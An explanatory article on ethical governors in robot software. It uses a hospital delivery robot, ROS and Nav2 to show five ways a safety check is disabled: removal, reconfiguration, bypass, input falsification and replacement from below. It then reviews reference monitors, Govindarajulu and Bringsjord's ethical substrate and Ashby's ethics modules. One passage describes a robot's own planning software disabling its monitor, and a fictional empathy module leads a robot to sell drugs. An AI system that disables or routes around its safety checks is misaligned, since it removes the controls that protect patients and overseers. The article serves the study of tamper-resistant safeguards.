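# Ethical governors in robot operating systems: how they are disabled and how they might be made tamper-resistant

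## How a robot's software is layered, and how a check in it can be disabled

An ethical governor is software that examines each action a robot is about to take and passes, changes or blocks it according to a set of rules. The rules might come from a safety standard, a hospital's policies, the laws of war or a theory of ethics. Researchers in machine ethics have mostly argued over which rules to adopt, how to write them in a form a computer can apply, and what to do when two conflict. But even a governor with faultless rules is useless if someone switches it off, and on most robots it would be one program among many, with no special status. In 2015 Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord proposed building it into the robot's operating system instead. Whether that would help depends on what else runs on the robot and who can access it.

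Hospital delivery robots make a good test case because they are already in use and their duties are easy to describe. One model, Moxi, whose jobs include fetching medication, was in use at 25 American hospitals in early 2026, according to CBS News' *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries*. A hypothetical robot of this kind, a wheeled cabinet with locked drawers, might have two rules. It must slow down near people, and it must never hand medicine to an unauthorised person.

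The robot can check the speed rule with its own instruments, which measure distance and velocity. The medicine rule is harder to check because no sensor measures authorisation, which depends on who somebody is, what job they hold and which patient the drug is for. Robot makers instead check something a machine can look up. Staff swipe a badge to load the lockable bins described in Relay Robotics' *BayCare Expands Autonomous Hospital Delivery with New Relay Robots* (2026). A hospital can set the steel compartments described in Aethon's *Zena RX™ Healthcare Robots* to require an employee's own PIN and, optionally, a fingerprint. These checks are narrower than the rule, since an unauthorised person with a valid PIN can still open a lock that requires only a PIN.

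### One command, from plan to motor

Say the pharmacy has filled a drawer and the robot's planning program has worked out a route to the ward. The program then sends out only a velocity, one metre per second forward with no turn. On many robots this message travels through ROS, the Robot Operating System, a free set of tools and message channels for robot programs. Quigley, Gerkey and colleagues (2009) described its basic parts in *ROS*. Each running program is a node, which publishes messages to named channels called topics. Every node that subscribes to a topic receives the messages published there.

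The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a communications layer that runs on top of a host operating system. Despite its name, it is not an operating system in the traditional sense, Quigley and colleagues wrote, because it does not manage or schedule processes. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) describes its successor, ROS 2, as a software development kit that runs on Linux, Windows or macOS. The kernel, the innermost part of the host operating system, and not ROS, controls memory, devices and what each program may do. For example, *Controller Manager*, part of the documentation for ros2_control, the ROS 2 package that drives motors, explains that the package's main loop requests a high priority from the kernel so that it runs on time. By default the user has no permission to set a high priority, and ROS cannot override this until an administrator grants it.

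In Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2, the velocity message can pass through a program called the collision monitor, which enforces something very close to the speed rule. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* explains that this program sits below the navigation software and filters its velocity commands. It receives commands on one topic and publishes them, altered or not, on another. The operator draws zones around the robot. By default, when at least four laser points fall inside a slowdown zone, the monitor halves the speed, for example from one metre per second to half a metre per second. Its basic rule doesn't distinguish people from objects, so a nurse and a linen cart slow the robot equally.

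The next program down converts the robot's forward speed and turning rate into wheel speeds. If the robot has two driven wheels of radius r, set a distance b apart, then to move forward at speed v while turning at rate ω, it must rotate the left wheel at (v − ωb/2)/r and the right wheel at (v + ωb/2)/r. For example, a robot with wheels of radius 10 centimetres, driving straight at half a metre per second, must rotate both wheels at 5 radians per second, or about 0.8 revolutions per second. ros2_control's *diff_drive_controller* describes such a program, which also stops the robot if no new command arrives for half a second.

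The command then leaves ROS. A driver, which ros2_control's *Getting Started* calls a hardware component, sends it through the kernel and over a cable, often a CAN bus like those in cars, to a motor controller. The controller is a small circuit board with its own processor and firmware (built-in software). It adjusts the current in the motor, which turns the wheel.

A designer could put a check at any of these levels. A check near the top has access to the destination, the contents of the drawers and the identity of the person at the keypad, but there are many ways to bypass it. There are few ways to bypass a check near the bottom, but it has hardly any information to use, because the motor controller receives only a speed, such as "5 radians per second".

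### Five ways to disable a sound check

The simplest method is *removal*, in which someone stops or deletes the check. ROS deliberately makes this easy. Researchers constantly swap programs in and out, so Quigley and colleagues counted the ease of inserting and removing nodes in a running system among its most powerful features. On the hospital robot, however, the collision monitor links the planner's topic to the wheels' topic, so removing it cuts off commands to the wheels and the robot stops half a second later. To keep the robot moving, the person must also connect the planner directly to the wheels, which can take as little as changing one topic name in a configuration file.

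*Reconfiguration* disables a check through its own settings. The collision monitor has an on/off switch, which Nav2's *Collision Monitor Node* says is useful for robots that start up docked, with a wall already inside the zone. Other settings can disable the monitor less visibly. If the slowdown ratio is set to 1, the robot continues at full speed. If a zone needs 400 points to trigger and the scanner returns only 360, the zone never triggers. The program is still running in both cases, so a technician who glances at the list of processes will find nothing missing. For the medicine rule, the equivalent is adding a name to the list of authorised staff. Something close to this was possible on a real hospital robot, Aethon's TUG. The American cybersecurity agency's advisory, CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, reported that an attacker with no login could add users with administrative privileges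 to the server that controls the robots.

*Bypass* leaves the check unchanged and sends commands to the actuators by another route. Several ROS nodes can publish on one topic, generally without any information about each other. While the monitor publishes half a metre per second, another program can publish one metre per second on the same topic, and the wheel controller will act on whichever message came last. Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues note in *SROS2* (2022) that ROS 2 by default lets any program join the network without authentication. Bypass too has an innocent use. After a stop, the monitor stops publishing zero velocity after a set time, one second by default, partly so that other software can drive the robot out of a tight spot. The TUG also had a bypass flaw. An attacker without credentials could connect to the control server and command the robots, and CyberScoop's *Hospital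 hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reported that the attacker could also open and close the drawers. CISA knew of no public exploit, and Aethon fixed the flaws in Version 24 of the server software.

In *input falsification*, the check still runs and commands still pass through it, but it works on false data. Laser scans arrive on a topic, so a program that publishes scans of an empty corridor there can get the check to allow full speed past a crowded nurses' station. A borrowed badge can defeat the medicine rule in the same way. Inspecting the check's code won't reveal the problem, because the code hasn't been changed.

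*Replacement from below* means replacing the operating system, firmware or circuit board beneath the check. For example, someone could start the computer from another disk that holds a copy of everything except the monitor, or unplug the motors and attach a new controller. A crude version is to wire a battery straight to an electric drawer lock. A check that exists only as a program cannot prevent this, because the layers beneath it determine whether it runs.

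The boundaries between the five are not perfectly sharp. The ros2_control documentation warns that a wrong wheel radius makes the robot faster or slower than expected. If someone enters a radius of 5 centimetres for wheels whose radius is 10, the wheels turn at twice the proper rate, and the robot moves at one metre per second when the monitor has approved half that. The check's settings and sensors are correct, but the wheel radius is wrong one layer below. This is closest to input falsification, since the check approves a speed that differs from the robot's real speed.

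### Who might do it

| Who | Access at the outset | Ways most readily open |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the hospital and its technicians) | The machine, the passwords, usually root access, plenty of time | All five |
| Thief | The machine and some tools, no passwords | Replacement from below, input falsification |
| Remote attacker | A network connection, plus whatever a software flaw yields | Bypass and reconfiguration; removal too, with root access |
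| Manufacturer | Source code, service logins, the update channel | All except perhaps input falsification, on every robot at once |
| The robot's own planning software | A running process that may publish messages | Bypass; often reconfiguration and removal |

Root access is full administrative control over a computer, including the power to change or stop any program on it. Attackers work hard to obtain it, but an owner often has it from the day of delivery, which makes owners harder to guard against. For example, a hospital whose robots arrive late because they move slowly through busy corridors has a motive to alter them, the means to do so and, quite possibly, a legal right.

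Manufacturers also keep considerable access to their robots after the sale. Aethon's staff in Pittsburgh monitor the robots at one medical centre around the clock, VUMC News reported, and a technician can look through the onboard camera when a robot is in trouble. This access was useful in the TUG affair. IT Brew's *JekyllBot5 could have allowed hackers to take over hospital robots* (2022) reports that the company released patches, and firmware updates for every robot, a week after a researcher contacted CISA. An update sent the same way could also weaken a check.

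The planning software might disable the monitor because of a bug, an objective that rewards only fast delivery, or instructions that an outsider has slipped into its input. If both run under the same user account, Linux will ordinarily let the planning software stop the monitor's process.

### The reference monitor

Computer security specialists worked on a version of this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would be writing their own programs. A legitimate user might turn hostile and modify the operating system so that it suspended its own controls. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may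 do. The list can be a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions in the cells. On the hospital robot, the cell in a particular nurse's row and the column for drawer 3 might contain "may open".

Anderson set three requirements for any working version. First, it must be tamper-proof, because altering it destroys any assurance it gave. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) specifies alteration by program or by hand. Second, it must always be invoked, for every program and for the operating system. If some programs are exempt, they become part of the security machinery and must meet the same standard. Third, it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, which the second volume equates with being able to prove it correct.

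Few systems of the time came close. Anderson's example was the Honeywell 635 computer with its operating system, GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own stretch of memory, but it lifted that restriction whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the check, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had already broken into it several times.

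The collision monitor on the hospital robot does no better. Anyone who can call its on/off service can switch it off, and commands from any other publisher on the wheels' topic bypass it. The monitor is a fairly small program, but a fair measure of its size includes all the code that can change it, including the ROS libraries and the whole Linux kernel. Its designers built it to prevent collisions rather than to resist sabotage, and Nav2's documentation describes it as an additional level of safety with no hard real-time safety certification.

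Anderson's scheme has gaps when applied to a robot. It assumes that something else identifies users reliably, protects the communication lines and keeps intruders away from the hardware. It therefore does not cover a thief who tampers with a delivery robot in a public corridor, or an owner who opens the robot's cabinet. Anderson also admitted that a manufacturer's staff could leave a hidden "trap door" in the underlying software, and the proposed remedy was to have vetted people write the security-related parts in a secure environment. The permission table suits the medicine rule reasonably well once a hospital has reduced authorisation to a list of staff, but it suits the speed rule badly because "may drive fast if nobody is near" depends on sensor data that someone can falsify.

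According to the report, designers have little chance of making a system secure later if they don't build security in from the start. This judgement applies directly to robots, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's proposal rests on much the same intuition.

### Resisting, recording and stopping

In practice, engineers cannot make a check tamper-proof, but they can give it *tamper resistance*, which makes it difficult or expensive to alter. Examples include welded cases and processors that start only signed software. *Tamper evidence* is a weaker protection that leaves a trace of an alteration without preventing it, like the foil seal on a medicine bottle.

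Whether tampering can be prevented or only detected depends on how much access the intruder has. Abela, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing*, studied this for monitors, programs that check other software while it runs. To protect a monitor from an intruder without root access, they isolated it in a container, a walled-off portion of the operating system. This added far less than one per cent to the running time in their trials, which used a chat program; they had not yet tested it on a robot. Against an intruder with root access, they did not try to prevent tampering and instead kept a log that reveals any later changes to its entries. The log relies on a stream of random keys from a separate security device, with a copy stored elsewhere, and can be used to verify entries made from start-up until the intruder gains full control. Such a log might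 well deter a hospital technician who has a job to lose, but it will not deter a thief, and it cannot stop a robot from running into someone once its monitor has been disabled.

Designers also choose what the robot does when its check is missing or broken. A robot that *fails closed* stops, while one that *fails open* continues without the check. The collision monitor fails closed by default, stopping the robot if no new sensor data arrive for two seconds. A robot moving at one metre per second covers two metres in that time, which is a long way in a corridor. The sample configuration in Nav2's documentation reduces the limit to a fifth of a second for the laser scanner. Setting the limit to zero turns the protection off, so the robot fails open.

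Failing closed can harm patients. A robot that halts whenever a scanner briefly fails will eventually block a bed on its way to surgery, and a drawer that stays locked because the staff database is offline keeps medicine from a patient who needs it. Failing closed also lets an attacker easily disable the whole fleet by jamming the sensors. And each needless stop gives the hospital's own technicians another reason to set that limit to zero.

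## The 2015 proposal to build ethics into the robot's operating system

By 2015 researchers had already written ethical checks for robots, such as the governor Ronald Arkin designed for armed ones. Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord, who worked on logic-based AI at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, were more worried about where such a check would sit. In *Ethical Regulation of Robots Must Be Embedded in Their Operating Systems* (2015), a chapter of a Springer collection on robot ethics, they argued that ethical control will be "at best dangerously brittle" unless engineers build it in at the operating-system level. They wanted to write the rules in formal logic, but they meant the argument to cover any way of mechanising moral or legal principles.

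### Two stories and two futures

The chapter begins with a story set in 2084, in which Illium Health runs a vast fleet of humanoid hospital robots. Their operating system, Robotic Substrate, descends from Unix, and a footnote compares it to ROS. After an economic collapse, society has given up the expensive logic-based regulation of robots. Illium finds that a lack of empathy in the robots caring for its dying patients shortens the patients' lives, which reduces its profits. It buys an empathy module, COLT, from a start-up. The chief robotics officer sees no ethical or physical risk and approves it quickly.

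One robot with the new module looks after a historian in his forties who has leukaemia and at most three months to live. His six-year-old daughter will almost certainly end up on the streets when he dies. Among his belongings, the robot finds a recording of an old television drama in which a chemistry teacher with terminal cancer makes and sells methamphetamine to provide for his family. COLT selects this as the correct course of action and instructs the robot to do the same.

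COLT's makers specialise in simulated emotion and have neither the expertise nor a business reason to add general ethics to their product. The robot therefore lacks general ethics without anyone having attacked it. In the chapter's other story, NATO has equipped all its military robots with excellent ethical controls, but these run above the operating system. A well-funded terrorist organisation steals one robot, discards the controls and uses the machine for its own purposes.

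Govindarajulu and Bringsjord then describe two possible futures. In Future 1, the operating system has only shallow rules, such as one that stops a robot from firing a loaded gun aimed at a person. These rules do not block COLT's plan to sell drugs to recovering addicts, and the stolen robot has no ethical controls left. In Future 2, the operating system contains a deep ethical reasoning system, the *ethical substrate*, which must approve every action before the robot carries it out, including actions that arise from modules written after the robot left the factory. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord state that in Future 2 the terrorists' easy re-engineering of the stolen robot "is simply not possible".

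To bring about Future 2, they propose the *Ethical Substrate Requirement*. Under this requirement, every robot operating system must include an ethical substrate between the lower-level sensors and actuators and any higher-level cognitive system, even if the higher-level system has its own ethical rules. Ideally, the substrate would also certify that every addition, deletion or update of a software module meets a set of minimal ethical conditions. They took the idea partly from the security mechanisms that ordinary operating systems apply to all applications, and more directly from the recent success of mathematicians and engineers in proving properties of an operating system kernel.

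On the hospital delivery robot, the substrate would sit below the planning program and above the motors and drawer locks. A command to open drawer 3 would have to pass through it to reach the lock, and the badge reader's data would pass through it to reach the planning program.

### The logic of the substrate

To show what such a substrate would do, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use *standard deontic logic*, a simple logic of duties. It starts from ordinary propositional logic, in which letters such as p and q represent states of the world or actions, and in which ¬ means "not", ∧ "and", ∨ "or" and ⇒ "if … then". It adds one operator, Ob, from which the other two notions follow:

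- Ob(p): p is obligatory.
- Im(p): p is impermissible. This is short for Ob(¬p).
- Op(p): p is optional, or neither obligatory nor impermissible. This is short for ¬Ob(p) ∧ ¬Im(p).

For the hospital robot, slowing down near people is obligatory, handing medicine to an unauthorised person is impermissible, and taking the east corridor instead of the west one is optional.

The chapter relies on two principles of this logic. The first, Ob(p) ⇒ ¬Ob(¬p), rules out having both a duty to do something and a duty not to do it. (The authors say this means the negation of an obligatory thing is optional, but by their own definitions it is impermissible.) The second is a rule of inference that if p logically implies q and p is a duty, then q is a duty too. In symbols, if ⊢ p ⇒ q, then ⊢ Ob(p) ⇒ Ob(q), where ⊢ means "it is provable that".

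Every module M must come with three lists, of what it treats as obligatory, optional and forbidden, and a knowledge base describing what it can do and what information it has. The module can work in any way, such as by neural network or, in the paper's example, by throwing darts at a wall. Let D(M) stand for the three lists and K(M) for the knowledge base. The robot, R, has a knowledge base K(R) about the outside world, and in Future 2 it also has its own lists, D(R).

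At its best, Future 1 tests each module separately. Suppose that M lists s as obligatory and p as forbidden. The local test asks whether doing s would make p obligatory:

K(R) ∪ K(M) ∪ D(M) ⊢ s ⇒ Ob(p)

The sign ∪ means that the premises are pooled. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat this as equivalent to asking whether the same premises lead to a contradiction, written ⊥:

K(R) ∪ K(M) ∪ D(M) ⊢ ⊥

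Strictly, the two match only if we also assume that the robot does s, because having a duty to do something doesn't guarantee doing it. The 2015 paper identifies this module-by-module approach with a method that Bringsjord and two colleagues published in 2006, so its criticism applies to Bringsjord's own earlier work.

The global test of Future 2 pools the robot's information, the robot's own duties and prohibitions, and everything that all the modules M, N and so on declare:

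K(R) ∪ D(R) ∪ K(M) ∪ D(M) ∪ K(N) ∪ D(N) ∪ … ⊢ ⊥

### The drug-selling robot, line by line

The worked example is a simplified version of the story about the historian. The robot has a general information-gathering module, GEN, and the empathy module COLT. In the table, lines 1 to 8 are premises and the rest follow from them.

| Line | Statement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | care (take care of the patient's needs) | COLT, as an obligation |
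| 2 | needs-money | GEN |
| 3 | ¬other-legal-activity (the robot has no lawful way to earn) | GEN |
| 4 | (care ∧ needs-money) ⇒ give-money | Robot's knowledge base |
| 5 | give-money ⇒ have-money | Robot's knowledge base |
| 6 | have-money ⇒ (sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity) | Robot's knowledge base |
| 7 | sell-drug ⇒ illegal-act | Robot's knowledge base |
| 8 | illegal-act is forbidden | Robot's designers |
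| 9 | give-money | Lines 1, 2 and 4 |
| 10 | have-money | Lines 5 and 9 |
| 11 | sell-drug ∨ other-legal-activity | Lines 6 and 10 |
| 12 | sell-drug | Lines 3 and 11 |
| 13 | illegal-act | Lines 7 and 12 |
| 14 | ⊥ | Lines 8 and 13 |

COLT passes the local test. Its check includes the duty of care and the robot's general knowledge, but not the fact that this patient needs money, so the reasoning stops before line 9. GEN also passes, because it contains only facts, with no duties or prohibitions for them to conflict with. The global test includes all eight premises, and an off-the-shelf theorem prover called SNARK found the contradiction.

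Line 1 of the example contains a difficulty that is easy to miss. COLT supplies an obligation, Ob(care), but lines 9 to 13 treat care as something the robot does. Standard deontic logic doesn't permit that step, since people and machines often fail to do what they ought to do. The rule that leads from Ob(p) to Ob(q) would turn the duty of care into a duty to break the law, which would conflict with line 8, but it applies only when p ⇒ q is a theorem, true by logic alone. "If the robot cares for this patient, it will break the law" isn't a theorem, because it depends on the patient being poor and the robot having no lawful income. It would become false if a charity offered to support the daughter.

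One way to rescue the derivation is to treat the facts in the knowledge bases as theorems. The rule then applies, but it also produces absurd duties. If needs-money is a theorem, then so is care ⇒ needs-money, and from Ob(care) the rule yields Ob(needs-money), which gives the robot a duty to ensure that its patient is short of money.

It is better to add the assumption that the robot does everything obligatory and nothing forbidden. Line 1 then becomes a plain fact, line 8 becomes ¬illegal-act, and ordinary propositional logic is enough for the rest. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord partly do this, because they list care as a plain fact in the robot's knowledge base as well as among COLT's obligations. The prohibition must also become a plain fact, because illegal-act and Ob(¬illegal-act) are consistent in standard deontic logic, where together they describe a robot that breaks a rule. With the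 assumption, the test shows whether the robot can fulfil all its duties at once, given the facts. That is useful to know, though it needs very little deontic logic.

Listing care twice also makes the two tests harder to compare. If care is already in the robot's knowledge base, GEN's local check derives illegal-act by itself. GEN passes only because the local test leaves out the robot's own prohibitions, so adding line 8 to each local check would expose the problem without pooling the modules. Pooling is needed to find the conflict if the duty comes from COLT alone, as it does in the story, because COLT's check would then lack the patient's poverty and GEN's would lack the duty.

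Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that standard deontic logic is a first approximation, and they mention Chisholm's paradox, a known defect that matters a good deal for a test based on contradictions. For example, a hospital robot ought to deliver a drug: Ob(d). It ought to be the case that if it delivers the drug, it logs a delivery: Ob(d ⇒ l). If it does not deliver the drug, it ought not to log a delivery: ¬d ⇒ Ob(¬l). The lift breaks down and the robot does not deliver: ¬d. The duties to deliver and to log deliveries together imply Ob(l), while the failure to deliver and the rule against false entries imply Ob(¬l). These obligations contradict each other, so the substrate would reject a sensible set of instructions about keeping honest records.

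The global test can also make the opposite error. In a footnote to the story, COLT invents a new, equally addictive drug that no law yet covers. Line 7, which makes selling the drug illegal, is then false, and the proof ends at sell-drug without reaching a contradiction. The test would approve the sale unless someone had also given the robot a rule against harming people and enough knowledge of pharmacology to apply it.

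### Repairing a contradiction

When the substrate finds a contradiction during installation, it could discard the new module. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also suggest a repair in which the substrate would isolate a minimal set of premises that produces the contradiction, find the smallest change that removes the contradiction, and alter the modules to match the corrected premises. One way to define "smallest" is to count the additions, deletions and edits, much as database researchers do when they repair inconsistent records.

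Counting changes is a poor way to choose which premise to delete, because the proof uses all eight premises and deleting any one would restore consistency. The substrate could delete COLT's obligation, the prohibition on illegal acts, or the fact that the patient needs money, and each would count as one change. To choose sensibly, it would need to rank the premises, with the designers' prohibitions near the top and observed facts protected from changes made only to restore consistency.

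The final step is harder still. The proposal describes it as the inverse of the process that generates a logical description from a module, but gives no method for it. If COLT is a neural network, deleting Ob(care) from its list leaves the network unchanged. Somebody would have to retrain the network and then check whether its behaviour had changed as intended.

### What a lower position protects

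The worked example compares a narrow check with a broad one, but does not compare different positions in the software. An ordinary program at the top of the stack could run the global test if it had access to every module's declarations, and a check inside the kernel could be as narrow as the local test. The case for putting the check in the operating system therefore rests on the two stories, which involve quite different dangers.

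Placing the ethical substrate at a low level helps against COLT, because a module that can reach the actuators only through the substrate cannot bypass it. The maker of a new module need not know or care about ethics. Anderson's second requirement for a reference monitor is that it always be invoked, and the Ethical Substrate Requirement is nearly the same requirement applied to robots.

A rule about where the check sits does nothing to make it tamper-proof, which was Anderson's first requirement. His third requirement, that the check be small enough to verify, looks hard to meet because the substrate would contain a theorem prover, a model of the outside world and the declarations of every module. That would make it one of the larger programs on the robot.

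It is also unclear at which level of the software the substrate would run. The authors compare Robotic Substrate to ROS, but a substrate inside something like ROS would run as an ordinary process above the kernel, so anyone with root access could stop it. A substrate inside the kernel would be harder to remove, although an owner with root access can usually install a different kernel.

The stolen NATO robot is the clearest example of the problem. A thief who can remove its high-level modules has physical access and plenty of time, so he can also erase its storage and install an operating system without the substrate. This replacement from below takes more work than deleting a module, because the new system needs drivers for the robot's arms, wheels and sensors, and the thief must work out any details the manufacturer has kept secret. But the terrorists in the story are well funded, and a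 stock operating system with free robot software would save them much of the labour. Future 2 makes the conversion slower and more expensive, but the 2015 proposal asserts that it is impossible and describes nothing that would prevent it.

The 2015 proposal makes a comparison with cars, noting that a speed limiter is of limited value if someone can disable it without spoiling the car, as many drivers can with instructions from the internet. This suggests coupling the robot's useful functions to the ethical substrate, so that the robot doesn't work if the substrate is removed. The Ethical Substrate Requirement does not ask for coupling, so an engineer could satisfy it to the letter with a substrate that can be removed without breaking the robot.

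Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) drew the opposite conclusion from the ease of such conversions. They argued in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that legislation must prevent misuse because engineering cannot.

#### Actions without labels

The lack of information at the lower levels is a serious problem for the drug-selling example. Near the bottom of the hospital robot's software, both a drug sale and a lawful delivery are a series of wheel speeds followed by a signal to a drawer lock. For line 7 of the proof to apply, something must classify these movements as sell-drug. The substrate could do this itself, but it would need a model of people, money and medicine. It could instead rely on labels from the higher modules, but it would then depend on the programs it is supposed to check.

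Other ethical checks have also depended on labels. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes Ethan, a system that Dennis and colleagues published in 2016 for unmanned aircraft. The aircraft's planner supplied candidate plans labelled with any collisions or breaches of the Rules of the Air, and Ethan ranked the plans according to the principles they violated. If the planner had left out a collision, Ethan would have ranked that plan better than it deserved.

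The four pieces of information that each module declares have the same weakness. A careless start-up might omit half of what COLT does, and a malicious one might submit a blank list of obligations, but neither would trigger a contradiction. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord allow for software that constructs the descriptions automatically, but such software has limits. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) applies a classic result of computer science to the problem. Suppose that a checker runs another program step by step to find out whether it ever stops. The checker will detect it if the program stops, but if the program is still running after a year, the checker can't tell whether it will stop tomorrow or never. No cleverer method works for all programs, and the same holds for predicting whether a piece of weapons software will ever operate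 a particular switch. Any automatic checker will sometimes give no answer or a wrong one. Programs with hidden functions that respond only to one particular input illustrate the difficulty in practice.

The result rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about one small module, or accept only modules written in a restricted form that a checker can handle. The substrate can also catch a false description later, because it must approve each action as well as each installation. If a module with a blank list of duties tries to open the morphine drawer, a check on the drawer can block it. Such checks work for simple rules about drawers and badges, but much less well for a rule such as "commit no illegal act".

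*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015), by a separate group, modelled ethical codes for several cooperating agents in standard deontic logic. It used a theorem prover called Hyper to show that a desired outcome was guaranteed if a certain code was operative. No proof about the code can show that it will stay operative on a stolen robot, because that depends on how well the machine is protected against tampering.

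### What the laboratory had built

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged that they were far from Future 2. Their laboratory had no access to the operating systems of healthcare or military robots. They wrote that as long as they could work only on high-level modules, hospital IT staff or enemy hackers could simply disengage what they built, however perfect it was.

With colleagues at other universities, they were adding four layers of ethical reasoning to DIARC, an existing robot platform. The first was a fast, shallow layer that examined incoming information, using a design modelled on the framework behind Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. If this layer flagged a situation as ethically charged, it passed the problem to a second layer, which searched for a similar case decided in the past. If the comparison gave no confident answer, a slower third layer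 used the deontic cognitive event calculus, a much richer logic that can express what an agent knows, believes and ought to do at a given time. The top layer added counterfactuals, such as "if Jones had been more empathetic, Smith would have thrived".

The paper acknowledges that this system fails the Ethical Substrate Requirement, which demands that all plans, actions and software changes pass through the ethical layer. The system fully examines only the problems that its shallow layer flags, so a plan to sell methamphetamine that resembled routine patient care might never reach the layers able to reject it.

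They also expected the substrate to be very hard to verify. It was already difficult to prove that an ordinary operating system meets its specification, and theirs would include an ethical reasoner in a logic of unprecedented expressiveness. Very few people then had the training to do such proofs. The authors put some hope in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that turned parts of the work into computer games so that people without training could help to verify software by playing. Govindarajulu's doctoral research had produced games in which playing amounted to finding a proof.

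Finally, they admitted that their logic did not account for empathy, which human morality seems to partly depend on. They were working on a logical model of emotions to fill this gap, so the substrate might eventually have contained something like COLT.

### From the operating system to the hardware

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to the subject with Atriya Sen, Jean-Claude Paquin and Kevin O'Neill in "Ethical Operating Systems", a 2018 chapter in the collection *Reflections on Programming Systems*. The editors, De Mol and Primiero (2019), in *Programming systems*, summarise it as an attempt to connect ethical reasoning in formal calculi with proof-based verification of the operating system. The five authors implemented their analysis and demonstrated its feasibility in a self-driving system. The chapter takes up the 2015 programme's call for proofs about the substrate as well as designs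 for it.

Verification meets Anderson's third requirement, and it would be a considerable achievement for a program of this kind. It rules out flaws in the code that an intruder or a badly written module might exploit. But the proof covers only the code that the engineers examined, so it guarantees nothing about the robot's behavior if a thief installs different code.

Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, proposed putting the ethical controls in the weapon itself, using built-in AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. In two simulations, the AI had to prove that an assailant's rifle must lock and that a police officer's gun must not. The second proof used the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful acts if the harm is neither intended nor the means to the good result. On an Apple laptop, the proofs took less than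 one second and three seconds respectively.

Those times affect where a check can go. The wheel controller on the hospital robot stops the machine after half a second without a command, so a substrate that needed three seconds to approve each command would keep the robot mostly stationary. A designer could have the substrate approve whole plans instead, but then it would not check the individual commands that follow. Keeping the gun locked until the proof is complete would make the officer wait three seconds to fire, but leaving it unlocked would give the assailant most of a second to shoot. Faster computers and better provers would shorten the delay, but the AI would still have to establish what the person holding the gun intends, which Bringsjord and his co-authors list as a requirement. A determined assailant would try to mislead the sensors.

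The three authors raise the objection that hackers can discard the AI in a weapon. They reply that they have long anticipated this and that their approach is to bring machine ethics down to "an immutable hardware level", citing the 2015 and 2018 chapters. They add that the challenge is very real and needs a longer discussion. However, the substrate in the 2015 chapter is a layer of software above the sensors and actuators, and the chapter describes no immutable hardware.

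Hardware that nobody can rewrite would stop a thief who relies on software alone, but it is hard to decide what to put in it. The robot's knowledge of the world has to change every day, laws change every year, and a mistake in an unchangeable rule is permanent. But if the designers fix only the theorem prover in hardware and store the premises in ordinary memory, an attacker can delete line 7, "selling drugs is illegal", from the knowledge base without touching the prover. The prover then works as designed and approves the sale. This reconfiguration is easier than replacing a chip.

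Another objection is that some manufacturers will sell guns with no AI in them. Bringsjord and his co-authors answer that the guarding AI could also be elsewhere, for instance in a city full of sensors, where it could detect armed men on their way to an attack and obstruct them. Removing the software from the gun would then achieve nothing, but everyone in the city would be under constant surveillance.

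### Ashby's ethics modules

Mick Ashby, a member of the Cybernetics Society in London, wanted a robot to be disabled if its ethical check was missing, rather than relying on placing the check where it is hard to reach. In the conference paper that introduced the idea, *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems*, he proposed that robots load *ethics modules* the way computers load device drivers. His example was a robot that carries a gun, gives tax advice and drives on roads. It would need valid modules for the gun law, tax code and traffic rules of whichever jurisdiction it was in, and if one was missing, it would automatically lose the matching ability. A hospital robot without a valid medical module might still carry linen but could not open its medicine drawers.

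The Ethical Substrate Requirement lacks this coupling, which fails closed. Ashby also described legislation that would oblige all autonomous AI systems to obey modules issued by a central authority under human control, with cryptographic signatures to expose forgeries. The manufacturer would be liable for the consequences if a car crossed a border and failed to switch to the local traffic module. If the right module was active but contained a badly ranked rule, the module's provider might be liable.

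The rules in the modules come from law and are ranked by priority, and they can veto any action that the robot's planning software proposes. This handles the drug-selling case more simply than searching for contradictions. COLT could keep proposing to sell methamphetamine, and the rule against illegal acts would block the sale each time because that rule outranks the goal of helping the patient. Nobody would have to repair COLT or decide which of eight premises to delete. The ranking has to be right, however, and Ashby leaves the ranking to legislators.

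However, the comparison with device drivers is weaker than it looks. A printer needs its driver because the driver contains the instructions for operating it, but a gun can fire without a module on gun law. The robot therefore needs a separate check that switches the gun off if the module is missing, and an owner or a thief can remove that check too. The link would be much stronger if the module contained something the gun needed in order to fire, such as a key to decrypt its control software.

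Genuine modules can also be misused. The rules depend on the jurisdiction, so a robot that receives false location data might load a more permissive country's module, which would pass the signature check because it is correctly signed.

The later journal version, *Ethical Regulators and Super-Ethical Systems* (2020), adds that designers could encode the highest-level laws in hardware to make them unhackable. Both versions call for tamper resistance, and for monitors that detect an invalid module, preserve the evidence, notify the authorities and put the robot into a fail-safe mode. In both, Ashby acknowledges that these measures protect the regulator, his term for the part of the system that makes the decisions, but not the pathways through which it acts on the world. His only remedy is to use sensor feedback to check whether each action has had its intended effect. If someone wires a battery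 to the hospital robot's drawer lock, a sensor might report that the drawer is open when it should be closed, and the robot could raise the alarm, but the medicine may already be gone.

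## Arkin's governor for armed robots

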